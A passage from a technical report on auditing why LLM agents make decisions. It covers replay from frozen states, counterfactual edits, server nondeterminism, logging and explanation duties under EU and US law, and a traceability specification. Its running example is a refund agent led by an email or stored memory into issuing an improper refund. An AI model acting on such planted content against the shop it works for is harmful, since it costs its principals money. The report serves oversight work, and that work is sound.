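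Bonagiri and colleagues tested these repairs on Python problems by running the corrected program. For web browsing tasks, they used a language model to predict whether the corrected run would succeed. They checked 30 repairs by hand in each of two browsing sets and judged 91% and 86% of them correct. A predicted success may be useful for improving an agent, but it should not count as an executed test in an audit because it is another judgement based on a record.

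The researchers also gave the right answer to the model that wrote the corrections, so the corrections could draw on it. The prompt told the model not to use the answer directly, but withholding it lowered performance on one browsing set by 21 percentage points. A correction informed by the answer might make a run succeed even if it is applied at a step that had nothing to do with the original mistake.

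DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, works on systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, gives instructions to others. It first splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task. For each attempt, a language model suggests what went wrong and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions. DoVer then restores a state saved just before the original plan or instruction, makes the change and runs the system three times.

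In the two groups of Who&When tasks, 17.6% of the changed runs succeeded, compared with 27.5% for a set of easier tasks and 49% for maths problems. Ma and colleagues counted a suggestion as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if at least two runs followed the new instruction but the agents neither solved the task nor made much progress. For the 99 attempts from one group of Who&When tasks, they validated 16 suggestions, partly validated 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the new instruction.

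In one inconclusive case, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. The rerun failed without testing whether jumping to the bottom would have helped. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of the inconclusive cases. An auditor should check that the agent carried out a change before concluding that the change had no effect.

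A success after a change can be misleading too, because the agent might have succeeded on a rerun without it. If an unchanged rerun succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of three reruns succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for this with a placebo, which restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue with fresh randomness. A change gets credit only for raising the success rate above the placebo's.

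Even with a placebo, a successful repair shows what could have rescued the run, which may not be what caused the failure. For example, an instruction not to pay, added just before the payment, would prevent an improper refund regardless of its cause. The auditor has to change the email to find out whether it caused the refund.

### Replacing one message in a conversation

A model's own earlier replies can make its later replies worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations in which the user revealed a task bit by bit. They chose 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In each conversation, they replaced every reply except the last, one at a time, with "Acknowledged". After each replacement, they resent the user's recorded messages and let the model write new replies.

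At least one replacement improved the final result in 63.7% of the conversations. In tasks with a pass-or-fail result, 48.4% had a replacement that turned failure into success. Most individual replacements made no difference, and about 11% made the result worse. Replies near the end of the conversation were no more influential than earlier ones.

These percentages overstate how often a particular reply caused the poor result. Li and colleagues selected conversations with poor results, so some would have improved on any rerun, and each had about six chances to improve. They therefore also used Qwen3-14B to rerun 40 conversations without replacing the reply. Replacing a reply raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.085 more than an unedited rerun did (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). This is good evidence that earlier replies affected the results, but the effect is much smaller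 than readers might infer from the 63.7% figure.

The effects of single replacements were not fully repeatable either. Li and colleagues took 60 of the replacements with the largest effects and ran each two more times at temperature zero. Only 43 (71.7%) had the same kind of effect in all three runs, whether they helped, hurt or made no difference.

The method also keeps the user's later messages unchanged, even if a different reply would have led the user to write something else. If the refund agent had first refused, the customer probably wouldn't have asked when the money would arrive. The replay therefore measures how a reply affects the model given the messages the user actually sent, but leaves out any effect the reply has by changing what the user writes.

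### An executed counterfactual from a frozen state

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent acted because of something in its history should test the claim by freezing the agent partway through the run, changing only the history it sees, and letting the same agent continue. They would also accept an estimate from a method that needs fewer resources, if researchers have validated it against such tests. They distinguish four kinds of change to the history, and the table gives examples for the refund agent.

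| Kind of change | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Corrects an error | Correct a wrong delivery date |
| Provenance swap | Keeps the words but changes their apparent source | Move the demand for a refund from the email to the stored memory |
| Placebo | Substitutes neutral text of the same length | Replace the memory with an equally long note about parcel sizes |
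| Counterfactual injection | Adds an error, an outdated fact or a summary | Add last year's refund policy |

Earlier experiments that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite suggest that such changes can have large effects. In one, models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory rather than from their own reasoning. In another, agents played 80 rounds of a game that rewards selfishness. Replacing the record of those rounds with a cooperative one raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

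Freezing the environment limits what the test can show. In the earlier example of a mistake that corrupted a database, correcting only the history pairs a correct history with a corrupted database, which might never happen in practice. To measure the mistake's whole effect, the auditor has to restart before it happened or repair the database as well. The environment can greatly affect an agent's performance. In a study of coding agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

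The standard also requires a replay certificate, a measurement of how well the restored agent reproduces the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why this is necessary with a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved and restored 24 states, using a fixed script in place of a language model so that any difference had to come from the environment. Every restored snapshot matched the saved one byte for byte.

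When 5% of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 restored states departed from the live run, and when 20% failed, 20 of them did. This happened because the snapshots left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. The restored copy had the right seed, the starting value that determines the sequence, but it started again from the beginning, so its tools failed at different moments. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run.

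The auditor has to compare a restored copy with a separate reference, which can be the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps. Rebuilt states matched the live run in all 24 cases. Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because the five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and agreed in all 24 cases. Checking the final result would not have revealed it either, because the script kept retrying until the tools worked and finished with the same result every time.

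A certificate can show either exact agreement or agreement between distributions. With exact agreement, a restored run with the same random numbers takes the same path as the original. With agreement between distributions, many restored runs have the same distribution of outcomes as many original runs, within a margin chosen beforehand. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured certificate in the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay. *ReplayRCA*, which they do not discuss, comes close to providing one. It repeats the recorded actions from the start and checks that every observation is identical before making a change. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) also separates the quality of a reconstruction from the accuracy of an attribution.

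Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed an experiment to apply their whole standard to an agent but had not yet run it. They also did not measure whether differences like those in their simulation would change a language model's decisions. Requiring a certificate is still reasonable, because without one an auditor may blame the email for a change caused by a badly restored state.

### Models on shared servers

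Exact replay is often impossible when a company runs the model on its own servers. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of tokens, but small differences in arithmetic remain. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests from several customers in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then be different. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed does not solve this, because it controls only the sampler.

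*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd. When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

The problem may be smaller on other systems. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which regenerated text matched the original in more than 98% of tokens when the sampling settings were fixed. But a 98% match leaves about four different tokens in a 200-token reply, and one is enough to change a tool call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with the same seed at temperature 1, and none of the four comparisons gave the same text. On a server they controlled, all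 34 calls reproduced the original text. Their sample is tiny, and they could not rule out that the hosted service ignored the seed.

Providers could offer exact replay. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a tractable engineering problem, although keeping the order of additions fixed makes a server slower. Exact replay would also be guaranteed only on the same hardware and software versions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider may replace the model behind a name without telling anyone, so an auditor could end up testing a different model.

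Where exact replay is unavailable, an auditor can compare refund rates over many runs. For example, they could restore version 2 of the refund agent 100 times with its history unchanged and 100 times without the memory. If the agent issued 80 refunds in the first group and 5 in the second, the difference would be 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 66 to 84. Server noise could not plausibly explain a difference that large. In version 1, the counts might be 90 and 80, with an interval of about 0 to 20 points. With 1,000 runs in each group at the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 13 points.

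These intervals cover only chance variation between runs. To measure variation in the service itself, the auditor should also compare two groups of unchanged replays, ideally interleaved with the changed ones. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends never reporting an effect smaller than the difference between unchanged replays.

Most audits have only one original run, so the auditor cannot compare the distribution of original outcomes with that of the replays. The auditor can still check whether the original decision occurs among the unchanged replays. If the original decision was a refund and none of 100 replays produces one, either the refund was very unlikely, with a probability below about 3%, or the restored state lacks something that mattered. The auditor should look for the missing part before testing causes.

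Full reruns are not always necessary. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test that takes less compute. It keeps the run fixed up to one decision, edits the context there, and samples only the next action many times. The test runs no tools, so later steps cannot add noise. It suits an audit of a single payment order, but it misses any effect the edited text had through earlier steps, such as a search the agent made because of it.

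### Tools with real effects

Replaying an agent that can make payments may cause it to pay twice. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always restore, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. Some actions, such as looking up an order, change nothing. Others can be reversed, as when a shop cancels a booking or refunds a charge, though this may not undo all the consequences. The rest are permanent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes restoring an agent's local files along with its context, but notes that this cannot retract an email already sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments and deletions is especially rare.

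The auditor therefore has to replace the real tools. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools that return prepared results, and Shah treats tools with real effects as outside the method's scope. Recorded results are more faithful, but they work only while the replayed agent makes the same calls as before. If the agent searches for something new, the log contains no result for that search. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had already diverged from the original run.

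A simulator can supply the missing results, but the replay's outcome then depends partly on how accurate the simulator is. If a simulated customer gives up more easily than the real one would have, the email may seem to matter less than it did. Sending the new search to the live service avoids this, but prices, stock levels and web pages may have changed since the original run.

An audit of one decision can avoid much of this difficulty by stopping the replay when the agent requests the payment. The auditor records the request without executing it and counts in how many replays it occurs. Earlier steps that only read data can use a saved copy of the shop's database, which also returns correct results for queries that the original run didn't make.

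Replay works only if somebody saved the necessary state when the agent ran. Ma and colleagues could not use the failure logs published with Who&When because they contained only the agents' messages. They had to run all the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step. An auditor cannot do this for a decision already made.

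## What audits and laws ask for, and which evidence meets it

An auditor can rerun a disputed decision only if someone kept enough information about it. European and American laws entitle people to some records and some reasons for decisions, but they do not clearly require anyone to keep the information needed to rerun a decision exactly.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring, so the rules cover the loan model from the earlier examples but not the shop's refund agent. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start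 and end of each use and any input that led to a match. The company that builds a loan model therefore decides for itself what to log.

A system's provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other laws say otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a September 2026 paper by Mahale, says that deployers, the organisations that use a system, have a similar duty. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so a general description of the system may be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did. If several companies' services contributed to a decision, each company keeps only its own logs, and there may be no complete record of the trajectory.

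These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore use an older loan model for years without having to keep logs under the AI Act.

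A European standard might eventually fill in the missing detail. Mahale reports that a draft on logging was open for comment until 20 August 2026, but such drafts are not public. The Commission asked the drafters only to cover everything in Article 12, which doesn't specify what logs must contain.

### Rights to reasons

The AI Act's logging rules require a record and its documentation rules require a general account, while its right to an explanation concerns one decision. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person believes that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

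The article does not require the deployer to explain what caused the model's output. A bank could perhaps comply by saying that a loan officer followed the model's recommendation and that missed payments were the main consideration. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations should go further and let people challenge decisions effectively. An applicant can hardly challenge a refusal based on somebody else's payment record without knowing that the model read that record.

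Mahale considers this right to have been in force since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But its practical effect is less certain, because the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act, not just to logging. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the right against it yet. The same doubt affects Article 73, which comes closest to requiring providers to identify a cause. It requires them to investigate serious incidents, and until they inform the authorities, they may not alter the system in ways that could affect later evaluation of the causes. It does not specify what evidence the investigation should use.

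The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court must see it and weigh the two sides' interests.

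The ruling therefore calls for an explanation of one decision, and the Court suggests giving a counterfactual. An auditor who can rerun the loan model could replace the applicant's missed payments with a clean record and might report that the probability of refusal falls from 70% to 10%. A transfer entropy computed from the bank's logs would not explain that individual decision.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons for that decision or say that the applicant can ask for them. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

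For credit-scoring systems, the commentary on Regulation B lets lenders identify the reasons for a decision by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants. This works reasonably well when the score is a simple sum of points. A language model does not award points, and its written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Replacing the suspected factors with realistic alternatives, separately and together, gives better evidence of the reasons. For consumer credit, Regulation B also requires lenders to keep recorded information used to evaluate an application for 25 months. That seems to include the context given to a model, but not the software versions and random numbers needed for an exact replay.

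### Three effects of one step

Mahale asks what a provider would have to record for an auditor to work out which step caused an agent's decision. The answer depends on the quantity the auditor wants to estimate, and the paper defines three:

- The total effect with fresh randomness is the change in the outcome when the auditor redraws one step and lets every later step run with new random numbers. Shah's basic test measures this.
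- The total effect with reused randomness is the change when later steps run again with the random numbers from the original run.
- The direct effect is the change when every later step must repeat its original action.

Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect with reused randomness gives the mediated effect, which is the part that passes through later steps.

A simulated agent with four steps shows how these quantities differ. Step 2 is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 is a tool call that copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values. Steps 1 and 3 are coin tosses that don't affect the outcome. In the original run, the retrieval and the tool call both returned 1, so the outcome was 1.

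| Step | Fresh randomness | Reused randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no effect | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3: no effect | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the irrelevant first step gets the same score as the retrieval because redrawing the first step also redraws the retrieval. Reusing the randomness removes this error but can create another. In one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. If the retrieval changes in such a run, the tool call changes in the opposite direction and the outcome stays at 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is then exactly zero even though its direct effect is 0.25 in size, so a total effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

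Mahale also compared the largest reused-randomness effect with Shah's point-of-commitment rule in 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule identified the tool call every time, while the largest effect was at the retrieval in 52 runs. Both answers are defensible, because the rule finds where the outcome became settled and the effect shows which step's action made the difference.

*ReplayRCA* uses a placebo that repeats the original action. Comparing each redrawn step with a placebo like this avoids both errors in this example and doesn't require recorded randomness. The effects are then 0 for the two irrelevant steps, −0.45 for the retrieval and −0.05 for the tool call. The retrieval's effect also has a magnitude of 0.45 in the runs where reused randomness gave zero. However, this comparison measures how much the step usually matters from that state, not whether this run would have ended differently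 given its particular random draws.

An auditor should report the direct and mediated effects with their signs, rather than the mediated effect as a percentage of the total. The percentage doesn't work when a step has two opposing effects, such as a retrieved document that supports approving a loan but also leads a later check to raise a warning. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the mediated "share" is 133%.

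### Reusing randomness when the contexts differ

Reusing random numbers is harder with real text, because a change at one step alters the model's probabilities at later steps. Suppose the original context gives the words "approve", "refer" and "refuse" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the changed context gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A common sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per word, each as long as the word's probability, then draws a random number and picks the word whose segment contains it. With the same random number, the two runs pick the same word only 60% of the time, because lowering the probability of "approve" moves the starting points of the other two segments.

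Maximal coupling achieves the highest possible agreement, which here is 80%. If the original run chose "approve", the method keeps that word half the time, because its probability has halved, and otherwise switches to "refuse", the only word that became more likely. "Refer" and "refuse" always stay the same. In general, the agreement is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each word:

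agreement = Σ min(p, q)

Maximal coupling needs the probabilities from both runs. Mahale found that with a large vocabulary, it can make the runs agree far more often than reusing the random number does. In tests on artificial distributions, maximal coupling gave 82% agreement, while reusing the random number gave as little as 0.4% with 100,000 tokens. Nobody has tested the comparison on a language model. Even at 82% per token, two runs would match for ten tokens in a row only about 14% of the time.

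The earlier dispute about counterfactuals also applies to maximal coupling, which makes the runs agree as often as possible whether or not the original sampler worked that way. Beckers showed that samplers with the same probabilities can give opposite counterfactuals. An auditor who uses maximal coupling should say so and check whether another coupling gives the same answer.

### A traceability specification

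From these calculations, Mahale derives twelve requirements for the record.

| Requirement | What the provider should do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Order | Identify the run, each step and the step whose output it used | Hold earlier steps fixed |
| 2. Step type | Label model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory operations and branches | Show which changes are possible |
| 3. Content | Save inputs and outputs, or save a hash and keep the content retrievable | Provide the original to change, and reveal tampering |
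| 4. Outcome rule | Save a fixed rule for the outcome that uses no model | Keep a judge's randomness out of the result |
| 5. Randomness | Derive each draw from a saved key that depends only on the run, step and repetition | Reuse the original randomness |
| 6. Probabilities | Save the model's probabilities when it samples | Allow maximal coupling |
| 7. Servers | Save the model, software and hardware versions, and whether batch size can change results | Separate the agent's behaviour from server effects |
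| 8. Tool effects | State whether each tool's action is repeatable, reversible or unsafe to rerun | Prevent a second payment |
| 9. Environment | Save the outside data each tool read, with the time | Keep the surroundings the same |
| 10. Retention | Keep the run's record as long as the technical documentation | Keep evidence until a dispute |
| 11. Several companies | Make one company accountable, or share an identifier and list who holds what | Reassemble the whole run |
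| 12. Reporting | Give the signs of effects and how often a ratio was undefined | Expose opposing effects |

Requirements 1 to 4 let an auditor reconstruct the run, and 5 to 9 let the auditor rerun a step with a change. The last three help the result withstand a challenge. About half cost little because they only add labels. Saving content and outside data costs more as use grows, and saving probabilities is the most expensive. The random keys cost nothing if engineers include them from the start, but engineers can't add them later. The keys would also have prevented the error in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots, which had lost their place in the random sequence.

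No provider has tried the specification, and its costs are only estimates. Mahale planned to test whether features recorded by ordinary monitoring tools, such as a step's duration or length, identify the steps that matter, but had no live system to run the test on. The ten-year retention period may also conflict with limits on storing personal data, but the paper does not analyse this.

Many audits can determine which component caused a decision without meeting all of requirements 5 to 9, although Mahale argues that the question has no answer unless they are met. For example, comparing refund rates over many replays requires a faithful copy of the agent and its environment, but not the original random numbers or probabilities. Those matter when the auditor wants to know what would have happened in one run with the same random draws.

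### Different questions about the same action

Different parts of one action can have different sources, as in the cancelled reservation example. Suppose the loan model refuses an application and records an income of €31,000. An auditor may ask which policy the refusal was based on and where the income figure came from. The first answer may be a lending rule and the second a payslip that had no influence on the refusal, so a single ranking of the context cannot put both sources first.

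Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, A³Bench, with 1,396 questions about the actions of simulated agents. The questions cover the policy behind an action, the origin of a value in it, the spread of an error or the source of unsafe behaviour. Each question has one labelled source, the point where the relevant basis first took effect, and may have intermediate steps that carried it forward. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the sources that both checked.

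Their own method uses small open models and does not need the model that acted:

1. Write an alternative to the action that leaves out the part in question, such as one that does not commit to the disputed number.
2. Give a small model the history and ask it to choose between the real action and the alternative.
3. Calculate how sensitive its preference is to each token in the history.
4. Give more weight to tokens related to the question, then rank the messages and tool results.

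The full system combines rankings from three small models and uses a language model to choose when their top answers differ. On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1 agents, it identified the correct source 64.5% of the time. When Liu and colleagues gave large models the whole record and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.4%, GPT-4.1 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.6%. They did not score newer models such as GPT-5.6, which drafted the labels for reviewers to check. ContextCite, run on the small models without the question, scored 37% to 42%.

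The question also affects how sources are ranked. In a further test on 40 trajectories, Liu and colleagues kept the action fixed and changed only the question. They scored each ranking as 1 divided by the correct source's rank and averaged the scores, so 1 is perfect and always ranking the correct source second gives 0.5. The average was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague one and 0.355 with one about a different kind of source. Those last rankings scored 0.695 against the correct source for the new question.

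These scores measure agreement with labels, not effects on the model. When the researchers also had the acting model's weights, some other models ranked the sources better than it did. This makes sense if the benchmark tests how well a method reads the record, but would be surprising if the labels captured what influenced the acting model. Liu and colleagues say their results do not establish causal mechanisms or assign responsibility to individuals.

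An auditor can test the two answers by changing the payslip and the lending rule separately. If the recorded income came from the payslip, it should change when the auditor changes the payslip figure to €41,000. Changing the lending rule should change the refusal rate if the model relied on that rule. If changing the payslip changes the recorded income but not the refusal rate, the payslip supplied the number but did not cause the refusal.

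### When only the final text survives

People often copy an agent's answer into an email or report and lose the record of how a group of agents produced it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put evidence of authorship into the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that makes certain tokens slightly more likely as it writes. An auditor who holds the keys compares each stretch of text with every agent's pattern and looks for the points where the best match changes.

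With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing ways of marking text assigned 74% to 84% correctly. Language models asked to work out which agent wrote each part of an unmarked text scored at most 32%. With four agents, they scored 28% to 32%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing if the agents wrote equal amounts.

Nian and colleagues also removed agents' names from the records of failed runs. Existing judges then identified the agent at fault in at most 4% of runs. When authorship was recovered from the marks, the judges identified the agent in 22% to 24% of runs, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were present. The marks help only if every agent used them while writing. Heavy rewriting weakens them, and the method does not deal with anyone who forges or removes them.

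The marks identify who wrote a sentence but not what caused it. If one agent recommended a payment because another had passed on a false invoice, the marks would correctly identify the first agent as the author, but an auditor would still need the invoice and the messages between the agents to find out why that agent recommended the payment.

### Auditing a closed model

Many companies can use a model only through a provider's service. An auditor can test such a model by changing the context, running the model many times and counting how often it makes each decision. This requires neither the weights nor token probabilities, but the provider must still offer the same model. Likelihood gain requires the probability the model assigns to text the auditor chooses, which a service may not reveal, and activation patching requires access to the model's internals.

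Liu and colleagues show that a small open model can help choose which parts of the earlier context to test. The auditor should still check the leading candidates on the model that made the decision.

The law may eventually make access easier. The July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex still requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. This duty also starts in December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems and to retain data. The Office supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but it does not supervise some systems provided by financial institutions. An applicant who was refused a loan cannot use these powers directly.

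### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Cost | One case or average | Main way of failing | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed measures | Logs of many cases | Little computing, much data | Average, with scores for single cases | Confounders, redundancy and synergy | X helps to predict Y |
| Judges and question-based rankings | One full log | One reading, or a few passes through small models | One case | Choosing a plausible but irrelevant source | The record points to this source |
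| Likelihood gain | Log and token probabilities | One pass per piece | One case | Dependence on reading order | Adding this piece to the earlier ones raised the decision's probability |
| Deletion and replacement | Token probabilities, or many reruns | One test per piece, more for combinations | One case | Redundant causes and unnatural prompts | Without this piece, the decision would have had this probability |
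| Shapley values and random deletions | Same as for deletion | Tens to thousands of passes | One case | One score can hide redundancy or synergy | This was the piece's average contribution across combinations |
| Resampling the reasoning | Ability to continue from partial text | About 100 runs per sentence on each side | One case | The same idea returns elsewhere | Replacing this sentence changed the decision rate |
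| Activation patching | Weights and activations | One pass per location, plus suitable prompts | One prompt pair, or an average over many | Unnatural activations and backup components | Changing this component changes the decision here |
| Replay | A restorable agent, tools and environment | Many full runs | One case | Incomplete restoration | From this state, the change altered the decision rate by this much |

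An auditor who can rerun the model should usually start by replacing a few suspected pieces of context, separately and together. This directly tests what most people mean when they ask whether an email or document caused a decision. Replay is better when the text may have influenced the decision through earlier searches or tool calls, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the restored copy, which needs a replay certificate. Patching is useful when the auditor wants to know how the model used the text.

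### The best uses of directed measures

Directed measures are most useful when a record is too long to test piece by piece. Suppose a bank has logged 50,000 loan decisions and 1,000 features of each context. An auditor can score every feature from the log without running the model, whereas testing each feature by deletion in only 100 cases would take 100,000 runs. The auditor can then rerun the model to test the 20 highest-scoring features. This saves a lot of work even if most of the 20 turn out to be irrelevant. The auditor should also test some low-scoring features, because a cause can score low if it is rare or works only in combination with other features.

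Logs are also useful when the provider has retired the model and nobody can rerun it. The auditor can ask how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the result. In the invented loan log, the model refused 50% of applicants who had the debt-advice document and 13% of the others, a ratio of 3.8. If the document had no effect, some other factor or combination of factors must have been at least 3.8 times as common among applicants who had it. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published this rule in 1959, in a debate about smoking and lung cancer. Missed payments easily meet this condition, because 67% of applicants with the document had them and only 5% of the others did. If the auditor had good reason to believe that no other factor or combination of factors differed this much between the two groups, the log would be real evidence that the document led to refusals.

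The best logs record some inputs that the provider randomised on purpose. Suppose the bank's software had added the document to applications at random, and the refusal rates had still been 50% with it and 13% without it. The auditor could then conclude that the document caused the difference, even without access to the model. At least 0.37/0.50, or 74%, of the refusals with the document would not have happened without it, although the log might not show which ones. While the model is in use, a provider could randomise details that should not matter, such as the order of documents, but it should not randomly withhold information that an applicant needs for a fair decision.
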